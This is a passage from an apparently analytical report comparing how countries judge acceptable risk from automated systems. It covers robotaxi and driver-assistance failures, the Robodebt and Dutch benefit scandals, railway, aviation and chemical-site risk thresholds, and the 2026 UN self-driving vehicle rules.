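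Semafor's *China slows robotaxi rollout after system failure* (2026) compares the Wuhan stall with a smaller one in San Francisco in December 2025, when a power cut knocked out traffic lights and Waymo cars stopped at them. Waymo resumed service the next day, while Apollo Go took four months. The two failures differed too much for this gap to show that Americans tolerate stalled taxis better than the Chinese do. The power cut was outside Waymo's control, whereas Wuhan police suspected a fault in Baidu's system, and some of the passengers in Wuhan were stranded in fast-moving traffic. The freeway ban is also evidence against greater American tolerance, because an American regulator acted firmly on incidents that injured nobody.

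### Driver assistance in China

A Xiaomi SU7 electric car hit a roadside pole on 29 March 2025 and caught fire, killing three people. According to Xiaomi, as reported in Yicai Global's *Chinese Regulator Forbids Carmakers From Overhyping Smart Driving Features*, the car was driving itself at 116 km/h under the driver's supervision when it detected a construction barrier and gave a warning. The driver then took over and slowed to 97 km/h but couldn't avoid the barrier. Insurance Journal (2025) reports that only seconds passed between the takeover and the impact.

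It isn't clear how much of this was a software error. The system detected the obstacle, but apparently too late for a driver who had been relying on it. A driver watching the road might have braked earlier. This is a common problem with driver assistance, because how well it works depends partly on whether drivers believe the advertising and rely on the system too much.

The government's response mostly addressed that belief. In April the industry ministry told carmakers not to use terms such as "autonomous driving" for systems that a driver must supervise, according to Caixin Global's *State reins in autonomous driving hype after deadly crash* (2025). ETSC's *China bans public beta testing of automated driving systems* (2025) reports that the ministry also stopped carmakers from testing new versions on customers' cars through remote updates without approval. Xiaomi changed "smart driving"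 to "assisted driving" on its product page in May, according to KrASIA's *After a fatal SU7 crash, China reins in "smart driving" hype*, but drivers could still use the system. The ministry described its meeting with carmakers as a clarification of requirements published in February, so not all of this was a reaction to the crash.

Xiaomi's weekly deliveries fell from 7,200 in the third week of April to 5,200 in the second week of May. Fortune's *Xiaomi EV sales fall after deadly crash false advertising claims* (2025) reports that Deutsche Bank gave several reasons for the fall, including the crash and a dispute over the advertising of a carbon-fibre bonnet. Deliveries also don't measure how many owners stopped using the car's driver assistance.

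In these cases, the kind of system predicts the reaction better than the country does. Three deaths in the Xiaomi case led to no suspension in China, while one injury in California ended Cruise's service. But the Xiaomi had a driver who was responsible for the car and the Cruise taxi had none, so the difference doesn't show that China is more tolerant. American regulators treated driver assistance much as the Chinese did. In December 2023, after an investigation into crashes, Tesla recalled about two million cars to strengthen the warnings in its Autopilot system, and owners kept using it.

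### Welfare debts in Australia and the Netherlands

A machine's error is harder to pinpoint in public administration. Australia's Robodebt scheme looked for welfare recipients who had under-reported their earnings. Recipients reported income every fortnight, but tax records gave an annual total, so the system spread the total evenly over 26 fortnights. A person might earn A$2,000 a fortnight for half a year, lose the job, and then correctly report no income while on benefits. The tax record would show A$26,000, which averages A$1,000 a fortnight. The system would flag A$1,000 of unreported income for every fortnight on benefits, and the person would have to prove otherwise.

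The software did the arithmetic correctly, but the rule it applied was wrong. Officials proposed the rule and ministers approved it, although social security law didn't allow a debt to rest on an average alone. The Royal Commission's 2023 report found that government lawyers had raised this problem before the scheme began. Automation made the rule far more harmful because officials had previously checked about 20,000 cases a year by hand, and the new system could start that many in a week. At that pace, it would produce 52 times as many wrong debts even if the error rate stayed the same.

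Newspapers reported many complaints from the end of 2016, but the government defended the scheme until November 2019, when it was about to lose a court case. It then stopped raising debts from averages alone, and in 2020 it promised to refund A$721 million.

Officials played a larger part in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. The tax authority accused parents of fraud over small mistakes, such as a missing signature, and demanded the whole year's benefit back. This all-or-nothing rule was the officials' interpretation of the law, which the highest administrative court upheld until 2019. From 2013, a risk model scored applications to help officials choose whom to check. For several years it treated the lack of Dutch citizenship as a sign of risk, which the Dutch data protection authority later found discriminatory. Even an accurate, unbiased model would have sent some parents into a process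 that ruined them over a trivial error.

The Dutch government resigned over the childcare benefits scandal in January 2021, while no Australian government fell over Robodebt, but this difference doesn't show that the Dutch tolerate less machine error. The resignation came two months before a scheduled election, which the prime minister's party won. In Australia, the Royal Commission began only after the opposition had taken office. In both countries, much of the anger was at officials who had ignored warnings and treated people as cheats. Nobody had measured how often officials made such mistakes without the software.

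### Why a reaction is weak evidence of tolerance

Chance alone can produce very different reactions. Imagine two countries with identical fleets of driverless taxis, each causing on average one death per 100 million miles, and publics that would both demand a suspension after a single death. Each fleet drives 50 million miles in a year. The chance that a given fleet kills at least one person is

1 − e^(−0.5) ≈ 0.39.

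The chance that exactly one of the two countries has a death is therefore

2 × 0.39 × 0.61 ≈ 0.48.

In almost half of such years, one country would suspend its taxis and the other would not, even though both had the same tolerance and the same machines. Real cases also differ in how shocking they are. A woman dragged under an empty car will provoke a stronger reaction than an equally serious injury in an ordinary collision.

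People also have to find out about an error before they can object to it. China's government controls the press much more tightly than the American or Dutch governments do, so silence after an incident there may mean that few people heard of it or that critics kept quiet. Operators also hide information. The DMV suspended Cruise partly for its lack of candour, so we can't tell how long it would have kept the cars off the road for the collision alone. When an operator succeeds in hiding an error, there is no reaction, which could be mistaken for tolerance.

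Liability law gives companies and governments their own reasons to stop using a system that makes errors. Waymo paused its freeway rides outside California without an order from the DMV, perhaps because a death on an Arizona freeway would have been very hard to defend in court after the findings in California. Robodebt ended when it did because of a lawsuit. Where victims find it hard to sue, a similar service might continue even if the public were just as angry.

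Governments also want the industry to succeed. The Star describes Beijing as weighing safety and anger over lost jobs against its wish to beat the United States in driverless technology, and interprets the return of licences as a sign that technology had regained priority. China had frozen approvals once before, in late 2024, after Wuhan residents protested that the taxis would put drivers out of work. A count of suspensions used to measure tolerance of machine error would include that freeze, even though the protest was about jobs.

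### What better evidence would need

The most useful evidence would be people's own use of a service before and after comparable errors in several countries. Suppose trips per available taxi fall from 20 a day to 14 in a city where a taxi has injured someone, and from 20 to 18 over the same weeks in a similar city where the news didn't spread. The error's estimated effect is

(14 − 20) − (18 − 20) = −4 trips a day.

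Counting trips per available taxi avoids part of the problem with the Shenzhen figures, but this number can fall because a larger fleet spreads the same demand over more cars. Researchers would also need prices and waiting times, because a cheap taxi can keep passengers who think it unsafe. They would have to exclude periods when regulators had stopped the service, since use then falls to zero whatever people think. To learn whether people react more harshly to a machine's error than to a human driver's, they would need the same calculation for a conventional taxi company whose driver had caused a similar injury.

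One event per country wouldn't be enough for a comparison, as the calculation about chance shows. Companies would have to report minor errors as well as notorious ones, in the same form everywhere. California's 2026 regulations expand the data that operators must report, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, but a comparison needs similar records from other countries. Apollo Go now covers 30 cities worldwide, so a fault in shared software could affect several countries on the same day, which would at least allow researchers to compare reactions to the same error.

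Ridership doesn't measure what pedestrians accept, though they share the risk without choosing to ride. Welfare has no equivalent measure, because claimants can't choose another provider. A benefits agency could offer a random group of claimants a real choice between a fast automated decision and a slower one by an official, tell them both error rates, and record what they choose. Unlike the welfare experiments in Britain and the United States, this would show what people accept when their own payment depends on the decision.

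## How existing safety rules handle national differences in accepted risk

Official risk limits are easier to compare than public reactions because governments publish them. Neighbouring European countries had different limits decades before regulators had to license robotaxis. Industries that sell across borders have dealt with these differences in several ways, some of which would suit AI better than others.

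### Three railway principles

EN 50126, the European standard for railway reliability and safety, names three principles for deciding whether a risk is acceptable, one each from British, French and German practice. *CLC/TR 50126-2* (2007), published by CENELEC, the European committee for electrical standards, gives guidance on applying them.

The British principle is that a risk must be "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) set out how this works in 2001, in HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*. A yearly risk of death above 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public is normally unacceptable, whatever the benefits. Below 1 in a million, regulators usually ask for nothing more. In between, the operator must keep adding safety measures until the next one would cost grossly more than it is worth. A measure is therefore required if

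cost ≤ disproportion factor × deaths prevented × value of preventing a death.

HSE put the value of preventing a death at about £1 million in 2001. It has never fixed a single disproportion factor. (In 2025 HSE was reviewing its ALARP guidelines for inspectors, but it did not intend to change the principles of the framework.)

The French principle, *globalement au moins aussi bon*, requires a new system to be at least as good overall as the equivalent system already in use:

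total risk of the new system ≤ total risk of the existing one.

"Overall" means that a new train may be less safe in a fire if it is safer in a collision by at least as much.

The German principle starts from the lowest natural death rate at any age, which the standard puts at 2 per 10,000 a year, among children of roughly 5 to 15. A new technical system must not add noticeably to that rate. Since a person is exposed to many technical systems, conventionally 20, each one gets a twentieth:

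0.0002 ÷ 20 = 0.00001, or 1 death per 100,000 people a year.

The limit becomes stricter if one accident could kill a very large number of people.

### One tram under three principles

Suppose a city plans a driverless tram line with 500,000 regular passengers (all the tram figures are invented). Engineers expect it to kill 4 of them a year. The current line, which has drivers and carries the same people, kills 3 a year. For £40 million, the city could add better obstacle detection, which would prevent 1.5 deaths a year for 20 years, or 30 in all.

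| Principle | Calculation | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| German | 1 per 100,000 allows 5 deaths a year, and the tram causes 4 | Accept |
| French | The present line causes 3 deaths a year, and the tram causes 4 | Reject |
| British | With a factor of 3, the city must pay up to 3 × 30 × £1 million = £90 million, and the upgrade costs £40 million | Accept only with the upgrade |

With the upgrade, the tram would cause 2.5 deaths a year and satisfy all three principles.

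These decisions depend heavily on the figures used. If the present line killed 8 people a year, the French principle would accept the new tram without the upgrade. Under the British principle, a poorer country that valued preventing a death at £100,000 would have to spend at most £9 million on the upgrade, so it could also run the tram without it.

Countries can also use the same principle and disagree about what it requires. *Is it safe enough?* (van Veen, 2014), a railway conference paper, describes ALARP as a common way to check that the cost of a measure does not outweigh the gain in safety, which means a disproportion factor of 1. Under that test, the city would not have to buy the upgrade, because its benefits are worth £30 million, less than its cost.

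Even the German limit depends on whose death rate is used to calculate it. The Danish Environmental Protection Agency's *Acceptance criteria in Denmark and the EU* puts the lowest rate in Denmark at slightly under 1 per 10,000 a year, among girls aged six to twelve. With a limit of a twentieth of that rate, the tram would be allowed just under 2.5 deaths a year and would fail even with the upgrade.

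### Living near a hazardous site

Limits for people who live near chemical plants and similar sites look even further apart. The Netherlands limits the risk at homes and other vulnerable buildings to 1 in a million a year. NIPV, the Dutch public-safety institute, defines this risk as the yearly chance that someone who stayed in one spot continuously, without protection, would die in an accident with dangerous substances. Britain's upper limit for the public, 1 in 10,000 a year, is a hundred times higher.

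In practice, the risk accepted from nearby factories differs much less between the two countries than their upper limits do, though the British limit is a hundred times higher. *Tolerable or Acceptable* (Ale, 2005) found that land use and levels of risk had ended up very similar in both countries, despite their different legal histories. The British limit is the point where regulators stop tolerating a risk, but operators must keep reducing risks well below it. HSE wrote that its upper limits "rarely bite". In the late 1990s, for example, the public's yearly risk of death from using gas was about 1 in 1.5 million. The Danish agency's review of practice in seven EU countries (which then included Britain) also found agreement on about 1 in a million for the general population.

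Ale also warns that criteria with the same number need not mean the same thing. One reason is that the risk of a chemical plant is an estimate, and different models give different estimates for the same plant. The Dutch responded by making everyone use the same method, and since 2008 the same software, because they considered comparable results more important than correct ones. But the software uses generic failure rates, so a company that installs extra safety equipment gets no credit for it. In Britain, HSE does the calculations itself and can take a site's own precautions into account. Germany defines reference accidents and requires a certain distance from them, without estimating frequencies.

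For accidents that kill many people at once, the difference is too large for such details to explain easily. HSE regards an accident with 50 or more deaths at one industrial site as intolerable if it is likelier than 1 in 5,000 a year. The Dutch criterion for 10 or more deaths is 1 in 100,000, and it becomes a hundred times stricter for every tenfold rise in deaths. For 50 deaths that gives

0.00001 × (10 ÷ 50)² = 0.0000004, or 1 in 2.5 million a year.

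The British limit is 500 times looser, though the duty to reduce risk also continues below it. HSE based the limit on the industrial installations at Canvey Island on the Thames, where ministers judged the risk to be just tolerable after debates in Parliament and some improvements to the site. Standards bodies define tolerable risk by "the current values of society", which in this case meant a political decision about one place.

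### One number for airliners

Aviation comes closest to a single worldwide threshold. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the US Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) guidance for large aircraft, applies the well-known figure of one in a billion to the average probability per flight hour of *each* catastrophic failure condition. Such a failure would normally destroy the aircraft and kill several people. The figure covers the aircraft's systems, such as flight controls, but excludes the main structure and some engine failures. It is guidance rather than law, and the FAA does not treat it as a target for the accident rate.

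The number goes back to Concorde. In the 1960s British regulators estimated that severe accidents happened about once in a million flight hours and that about 10% of them came from the design of the aircraft's systems. They wanted Concorde to do better than that, and later assumed that an aircraft has up to 100 possible catastrophic failures:

1 in 1,000,000 × 10% ÷ 100 = 1 in 1,000,000,000.

The regulators started from the accident record of the time, an approach close to the French railway principle, and turned it into an absolute threshold. Nobody asked the public in any country what risk it would accept. The FAA has kept the threshold because aircraft designed with it have proved acceptably safe in service.

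A fleet of 1,000 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year for 30 years would accumulate 90 million hours. If any one type of catastrophic failure occurred at exactly the limit, it would have about a 9% chance of happening at least once in that time.

Engineers can work with such a small number because they can measure how often components fail and then combine the results. If each of two independent control channels fails once in 100,000 hours, both will fail during the same one-hour flight about once in 10 billion flights. The FAA also requires that no single failure can cause a catastrophe, in principle however unlikely that failure is. Exhaustive testing for design mistakes may be impossible in complex systems, including their software, so the guidance relies on a rigorous development process, with more rigour for functions whose failure would be more dangerous.

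Countries also had strong reasons to agree. Airliners carry passengers of many nationalities across borders, so a lax regulator puts other countries' citizens at risk. Manufacturers want the rules to match because, to sell on both sides of the Atlantic, they must satisfy both authorities wherever the rules differ, as the FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024) explains. When the FAA proposed a revision in 2022, almost every organization that commented asked it to move closer to the European text.

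Agreement was still slow, even though the American, European, Canadian and Brazilian authorities already agreed on the number and were mostly settling how to deal with hidden failures. They saw a need for common assessment criteria, and a working group recommended some in 2010. The European Union adopted them in 2020 and the United States in 2024, with some differences remaining.

According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, the European regulator also plans to apply the number to a new kind of aircraft, electric air taxis that carry passengers over congested areas.

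### Common targets for railway parts

European railway law leaves more room for national differences. Member states used to carry out their own assessments of equipment that others had already found safe, as the European Commission noted in 2009. A company that sold signalling in ten countries might have to prove the same thing ten times. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1136* (2015) therefore set two common design targets for electrical and electronic systems:

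- If a failure could lead directly to an accident with multiple deaths, it may happen at most once in a billion operating hours.
- If it could lead directly to an accident that typically affects very few people and kills at least one, it may happen at most once in 10 million operating hours.

These are the strictest targets a country can normally demand before it recognizes another country's approval. A company doesn't always need them, because it can also show that a risk is acceptable by following an established code of practice or comparing its system with a similar one.

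The regulation keeps the risk of a part separate from the risk of the whole railway. To make this clear, the Commission changed the name of the targets from "risk acceptance criteria" to "harmonised design targets", and it forbids their use as overall targets for a country's railways. Two countries can therefore accept the same signalling computer and still disagree about how many railway deaths a year are acceptable. Each can pursue its own level of risk through speed limits, staffing or barriers at level crossings.

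A country may also demand a stricter target through a notified national rule if it needs one to maintain its existing level of safety. A company may use a looser target if it can show that the existing level will not fall. Both exceptions protect the level of safety a country already has, as the French principle does.

Mutual recognition works here because everyone follows the same assessment process, so an authority can check another's work without repeating it. According to the ORR, Britain's rail regulator, recognition now extends beyond the EU to the member states of OTIF, an intergovernmental organization for international rail transport that has adopted equivalent requirements. The strict targets probably help too, because a country with a cautious public compromises little by accepting a signalling computer that fails dangerously once in a billion hours.

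### National levels of protection in food trade

The World Trade Organization (WTO) agreement on food safety and animal and plant health, in force since 1995, lets each member choose its own "appropriate level of protection", which many governments call the acceptable level of risk. The measures a member uses to reach that level, such as bans or inspection rules, must rest on scientific evidence and a risk assessment, and must not restrict trade more than necessary. Members also must not set arbitrarily different levels in comparable situations if this results in discrimination or a disguised restriction on trade.

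A dispute over salmon shows how the consistency requirement works. Australia banned imports of uncooked salmon to keep out fish diseases, but it allowed imports of live ornamental fish and of herring for bait, which were at least as likely to carry disease. In 1998 the WTO's Appellate Body accepted that a country may aim for zero risk, but ruled against Australia because it applied that standard to salmon and not to the other fish.

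The agreement works mainly because a country that objects can bring a case and, if it wins, retaliate. These steps don't always end a dispute. Also in 1998, the Appellate Body found that the EU had no adequate risk assessment for its ban on beef from cattle treated with growth hormones. The EU kept the ban, and from 1999 the United States imposed tariffs on European goods worth about $117 million a year. A settlement in 2009 gave American producers more access for hormone-free beef. In effect, the EU accepted tariffs, and later more imports, so that it could keep a stricter level of protection than its evidence could support. The procedure has been weaker since December 2019, when the Appellate Body lost its quorum. Since then, a losing country has been able to block a ruling by appealing it, because the Appellate Body can't hear the case.

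### Which of these conditions AI meets

Measurable failure is the criterion AI systems meet least well, at least for rare disasters. Testing alone would take about 3 billion hours without a failure to show, with 95% confidence, that the failure happens no more than once in a billion hours. Waymo's 270 million driverless miles come to about 11 million hours if the cars averaged 25 miles an hour. That is enough to estimate how often they injure people, but confirming a one-in-a-billion target would take nearly 300 times as many hours. Waymo's software also changed over those miles, and in aviation a changed aircraft system needs at least a check that its safety assessment still holds.

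Multiplying small probabilities, as aircraft engineers do, helps less with AI because most errors of a trained model are what the railway regulation calls *systematic failures*, which recur under a particular combination of inputs or conditions. A car that mistakes a certain kind of roadworks for open road will do so whenever the same conditions recur, and so will every other car with the same software. Adding a second copy of the model offers no protection, because it makes the same mistake. Even a different model may share the error if its developers trained it on similar data.

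Neither the railway nor the aviation industry relies on its numerical safety target for systematic faults such as design errors. The railway regulation instead requires suitable safety and quality processes, and the aviation guidance takes a similar approach. A committee that copied "one in a billion" into an AI standard would be using a figure that aircraft engineers apply to hazards they can control statistically. It could more plausibly adopt the practice of requiring a more rigorous development process where an error would do more harm. But regulators have decades of experience judging which processes produce reliable flight software, and much less judging which produce reliable trained models.

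Regulators can measure the rate of some frequent, minor errors. An AI that reads X-rays, for example, makes enough mistakes in a few thousand scans to measure the rate, provided that someone establishes the right diagnosis. But countries may disagree about which of a chatbot's pieces of advice are errors, and they would then need a common way of counting errors before they could set a common limit. The Dutch rules for chemical plants adopted a common way of counting, but it ignored local precautions.

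Countries also share the risks of AI less than they share the risks of aircraft. A robotaxi in Wuhan mostly endangers people in Wuhan, so other governments have less reason to object if China accepts a higher risk there. They have more reason to care when the same software drives cars in their own cities, because a fault found in one country then exists in the others. This is a good reason to share incident reports, but a weaker reason to set a common limit on harm.

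Mutual recognition looks feasible for parts of a system. Countries could agree on how often a self-driving car's brakes, sensors or computer may fail and accept each other's tests, while each set its own limit on crashes. A stricter country could then admit the same car at lower speeds or on fewer roads. How the car behaves in traffic is harder to approve once for everyone, because a record from wide Arizona roads is limited evidence about Naples. (The 2026 international rules for self-driving vehicles have to deal with this problem.)

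A dispute procedure depends on a stated level of protection, and few governments have stated one for AI. The WTO's food agreement wouldn't cover most AI products. Its agreement on technical barriers to trade would more likely cover a self-driving car, and under that agreement scientific information is only one of several things to consider. But suppose rules like those for food did apply, and a government required robotaxis to be ten times as safe as human drivers because its citizens mind machine errors more. It could probably defend that level, since each member may choose its own, as long as the requirement covered domestic and foreign robotaxis alike. It would have more trouble if it exempted a local manufacturer or banned a particular car without evidence that the car fell short of the required level.

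## The United Nations rules for self-driving vehicles

Most large car markets have now backed a single safety standard for self-driving vehicles. On 24 June 2026 the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a United Nations body, voted for two sets of rules with the same technical content. Both require an automated driving system to be at least as safe as a "competent and careful human driver". Neither sets a maximum death rate, and the countries involved haven't settled whether this driver is the same in every country.

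The rules exclude driver assistance, so they don't affect the disagreement between Denmark and Sweden about Tesla's software.

### Two treaties and two dates

The Forum is part of the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) and works under two treaties. Members of the 1958 treaty include the EU, Japan and South Korea, where an authority must approve each type of vehicle before it can be sold, and members accept one another's approvals. The United States, China and Canada belong only to the 1998 treaty. That treaty produces common texts, and each country decides separately whether to make them law, as Inside Global Tech (2026), a law firm's blog, explains.

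| | Global Technical Regulation No. 26 | UN Regulation No. 185 |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty | 1998 | 1958 |
| Vote on 24 June 2026 | 13 countries in favour, including the United States, China and Canada | Unanimous, with more than half of the 62 parties voting |
| Legal effect | Template for national law | Binding on parties that apply it |
| Approvals valid in other countries | No | Yes |
| Status in early December 2026 | Established | Draft, due to take effect around 30 January 2027 |

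The voting figures come from The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026), which also gave January 2027 as the expected starting date. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reported that the rules were expected to take effect in about a month. For Regulation No. 185, the definitive source on the date is a treaty notice that the United Nations (2026) issued on 30 July. Under that notice, the regulation takes effect after six months unless more than a fifth of the 62 parties object. Blocking it would take 13 objections, which seems unlikely after a unanimous vote. A party can also accept the regulation but give notice that it will delay applying it.

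The global technical regulation needed no such waiting period. According to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), a notice from the American road-safety regulator, the Forum's vote is enough to establish it. Each party to the 1998 treaty should then begin its own process for adopting all or part of the text, and a party that finds it can't do so explains why in writing. The regulation places no new duties on a robotaxi company in a country until that country adopts it.

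The United States will almost certainly not copy the UN text into its own rules, according to *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* by the law firm Sidley. American manufacturers certify their own cars, and the law requires federal vehicle standards to be specific and objective, which the UN text mostly isn't. NHTSA is instead updating its voluntary guidance and will take comments until July 2027.

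### How careful is a careful driver?

Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* (2026) gives the central principle as worded in January. A system must not pose an unreasonable risk, and it must drive at least as safely as a "competent and careful human driver" would. The second requirement is a relative threshold, and it is stricter than matching the average driver, because average crash statistics include people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at a phone. How much stricter depends on which drivers are excluded from the average.

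Suppose that drunk drivers do 2% of a country's driving and cause 30% of its road deaths (the figures are invented). Everyone else causes 70% of the deaths in 98% of the driving, so their death rate relative to the average is

0.70 ÷ 0.98 ≈ 0.71.

A system that matches the sober drivers is about 1.4 times as safe as the average driver. Now suppose that a stricter authority also leaves out people who speed or use a phone, and that the remaining drivers do 80% of the driving and cause 20% of the deaths:

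0.20 ÷ 0.80 = 0.25.

A self-driving vehicle that matched these drivers would be four times as safe as the average driver, close to the four to five times found in the surveys in China and South Korea. The rule "at least as safe as a careful driver" can therefore be lenient or demanding, depending on how "careful driver" is defined.

The other requirements don't supply a number either. The January draft, as quoted in Sidley's analysis, requires that the system's driving behaviour "shall not cause a collision". Taken literally, this is a threshold of zero, and no amount of testing could show that a system meets it. If a collision is unavoidable, the system must aim to make it less severe.

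The drafters had not fully settled whose safety the rules should protect. In May, the organization Sentient Futures proposed counting animals as road users. Some experts wondered whether cars would then have to respond to insects, according to UNECE's *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), and the drafters agreed to return to the proposal in July.

### What replaces a numerical limit

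A Japanese official who co-chaired the drafting group told the Forum in March that the rules rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, a safety case, and monitoring of cars in service than on strict tests with pass marks.

Approval depends mainly on the safety case, which consists of claims, evidence, and arguments for why the evidence supports the claims. A company might claim that its taxi poses no unreasonable risk in one city at up to 60 km/h. One supporting claim could be that the taxi notices pedestrians at night as early as a careful driver would, with evidence from track tests, trial driving and a million simulated encounters. The authority judges whether the argument is convincing rather than comparing one figure with another. It can ask whether the simulated pedestrians behave like real ones, and may demand more tests.

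The manufacturer must also describe the conditions in which the system is meant to operate, such as the area, types of road, speeds and weather. These conditions matter when comparing countries, because a safety case for dry, wide streets doesn't automatically cover narrow, icy ones.

Audits check the manufacturer, which needs a safety management system that covers development, production and use, with periodic independent audits, both internal and external. An auditor might look at whether engineers who discover a fault can delay a software release. A good audit result makes the safety case more credible, but a well-run company can still misjudge how often its cars will crash.

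Monitoring can catch that mistake. The manufacturer must keep track of its cars, investigate safety problems and report them to the authorities. For example, a safety case might predict one serious injury per 10 million kilometres, or 5 in the fleet's first 50 million, but the fleet causes 12. If the prediction were right, chance alone would produce 12 or more injuries only about 0.5% of the time. The authority would therefore have good grounds to reopen the approval, though people would already have been hurt.

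In October the European Commission therefore proposed indicators that could give earlier warning, such as the distance to the car ahead. According to a summary by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), an online index of vehicle rules, the test of these indicators used 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes from SHRP2, a study that recorded American drivers. Distance to the car ahead scored 0.883 at telling crashes from normal driving, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect indicator scores 1. But a gap that signals danger on an American highway may be ordinary in a crowded Asian city, so a common warning level could raise many false alarms there. The Commission also proposed extending the analysis to other data.

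Other proposals from the same meeting show where the method is weakest. Britain listed requirements in Regulation No. 185 that have no matching instructions for assessing them. Japan raised the problem of "end-to-end" systems, in which a single AI model does everything from interpreting camera images to choosing a manoeuvre. Because it is hard to see why such a model made a decision, it is harder to argue that the model will behave safely in untested situations. The European Commission also suggested requiring a recovery plan for failures of a whole fleet, like the one in Wuhan.

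### The guidance and "national specificities"

The regulations leave the careful driver mostly undefined. A separate guidance document, which has less legal weight, is supposed to help. Its draft of 15 May aimed to support the rules "without introducing new obligations", according to UNECE's *ADS* (2026).

UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026) summarizes an explanation of the driver concept that Britain proposed on 31 May, and a revised text for the July meetings. Under Britain's proposal, the manufacturer should explain how it determines and applies the concept, "accounting for national specificities", and may do so in different ways. The revised text kept that phrase. It also described the driver as a general concept that applies whatever the technology, and did not presume any one approach to be better than another. Manufacturers could combine approaches, but they should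 select and interpret data on human drivers appropriately.

Both versions mention approaches that use a reference driver and approaches that look at behaviour. A reference driver is usually a simple model of how a person reacts in an emergency. If the model driver could have avoided a collision, the machine must avoid it too. The distance that the driver needs to stop is

speed × reaction time + speed² ÷ (2 × braking rate).

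A half-second difference in the model driver's reaction time changes which crashes count as failures. At 50 km/h, with braking of 7 metres per second squared, a driver who reacts in one second needs about 28 metres to stop, and one who reacts in a second and a half needs about 35. If a child runs into the road 30 metres ahead, only the first driver stops in time, so a machine that hits the child has failed by comparison with the first driver but not with the second.

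Models like this can also leave out much of what makes a driver careful, such as slowing down near a school before any child appears. A behaviour-based approach could cover this by checking whether the machine keeps its distance, gives way and slows down where a careful person would.

"National specificities" is the phrase that matters most for differences between countries, and it has at least two possible meanings. It could mean that the careful driver meets the same standard everywhere but adapts to local conditions, watching for scooters on both sides in Hanoi and for moose in northern Sweden. Or it could mean that the standard itself varies, with each country's standard of care taken from local crash statistics. The summaries of the two texts don't make clear which meaning is intended.

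The Forum has not adopted either version. At its session of 14–18 September, UNECE's working party on automated vehicles forwarded a revised draft of the whole guidance document for discussion in November and possible adoption in March 2027, according to UNECE's *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026). The session report doesn't reproduce the paragraph on the driver, so "national specificities" is best treated as proposed wording. Some countries had wanted to finish the guidance sooner, but others warned that changing the timetable could jeopardize consultations at home. As a result, Regulation No. 185 should take effect several weeks before the Forum can adopt the guidance on the regulation's main requirement.

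Work on interpretation has continued since then in a new workshop where countries compare how they apply both regulations. The workshop first met on 15 October, with Canada, France and Japan as co-chairs, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026).

### The European figure and the Chinese standards

The EU has had its own rules since 2022, and they do contain a number. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) covers fully automated vehicles that serve a predefined area or route, or park themselves. It defines unreasonable risk as a higher risk to occupants and other road users than a manually driven vehicle poses in comparable services and situations, which sets the maximum ratio of automated to manual risk at one. Manufacturers choose their own acceptance criteria, taking into account any accident data, the record of competently and carefully driven vehicles,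 and the state of the art.

In the original text, a footnote to this provision gives an indicative criterion of 1 death per 10 million hours of operation, which the Commission based on EU accident data for cars, trucks, buses and coaches. A manufacturer may use another measure if it can show that the risk is not unreasonable, so the figure isn't a legal limit. The regulation is still in force, though the EU has amended it, most recently in March 2026.

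A fleet of 1,000 taxis, each driving ten hours a day, would cover 3.65 million hours a year, so the figure corresponds to about one death every 2.7 years. Showing with 95% confidence that a system meets the figure, using driving data alone, would take about 30 million hours without a death. That is nearly three times Waymo's estimated total of driverless hours, but a hundredth of what aviation's one-in-a-billion standard would require.

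A single European average also hides large differences between places and types of vehicle. The European Transport Safety Council, an independent road-safety organization, warned in comments on draft EU rules that old national data covering many kinds of vehicle could produce too lenient a limit for a car that only parks itself. It asked for recent data from the specific area and service, and for a limit stricter than the current level of safety. Local data would make the comparison fairer, but would also give neighbouring cities different limits.

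China is using the UN text as a starting point. Two days after the vote, its industry ministry announced that it was speeding up work on mandatory national standards, according to Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026). The standards will have more detailed technical requirements for cars that can drive themselves under some conditions, whether or not a person must be ready to take over, and stronger rules on training and informing users.

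A more detailed standard isn't necessarily stricter. A Chinese standard might set an exact test, such as stopping for a pedestrian who appears at a given distance, and that test could be easy or hard to pass. But it would show what China accepts, which a safety case may not. The 1998 treaty allows countries to go beyond the common text, so the plan doesn't violate it. However, a manufacturer could satisfy the UN rules and still have to pass separate tests in China.

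### Local drivers or one reference driver

The choice of human benchmark can matter more than the multiple attached to it. Take two countries with the same amount of driving per person. One has 3 road deaths per 100,000 people a year and the other has 18. Suppose that machines take over all the driving, and that both countries require them to be 4.5 times as safe as local drivers:

3 ÷ 4.5 ≈ 0.7 deaths per 100,000 people a year

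18 ÷ 4.5 = 4 deaths per 100,000 people a year.

The second limit is six times the first and exceeds the 3 deaths per 100,000 that human drivers already cause in the safer country.

A common reference driver would narrow the gap without closing it. Road deaths depend on how people drive, but also on whether roads have barriers, how many people travel by motorcycle and how quickly ambulances arrive. Suppose that drivers from the safer country would cause 9 deaths per 100,000 on the other country's roads, half as many as the local drivers but three times as many as at home. If both countries use these drivers as the benchmark, the second country's limit becomes

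9 ÷ 4.5 = 2 deaths per 100,000 people a year.

The EU's indicative figure of one death per 10 million hours of driving gives a different result again. If each country has 200 hours of driving per inhabitant a year, 100,000 people account for 20 million hours, so the figure permits 2 deaths a year per 100,000 people in both countries.

| Rule | Limit in the country with 3 deaths | Limit in the country with 18 deaths |
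|---|---|---|
| 4.5 times as safe as local drivers | 0.7 | 4 |
| 4.5 times as safe as a common driver on local roads | 0.7 | 2 |
| 4.5 times as safe as drivers in the safer country on their own roads | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 1 death per 10 million hours | 2 | 2 |

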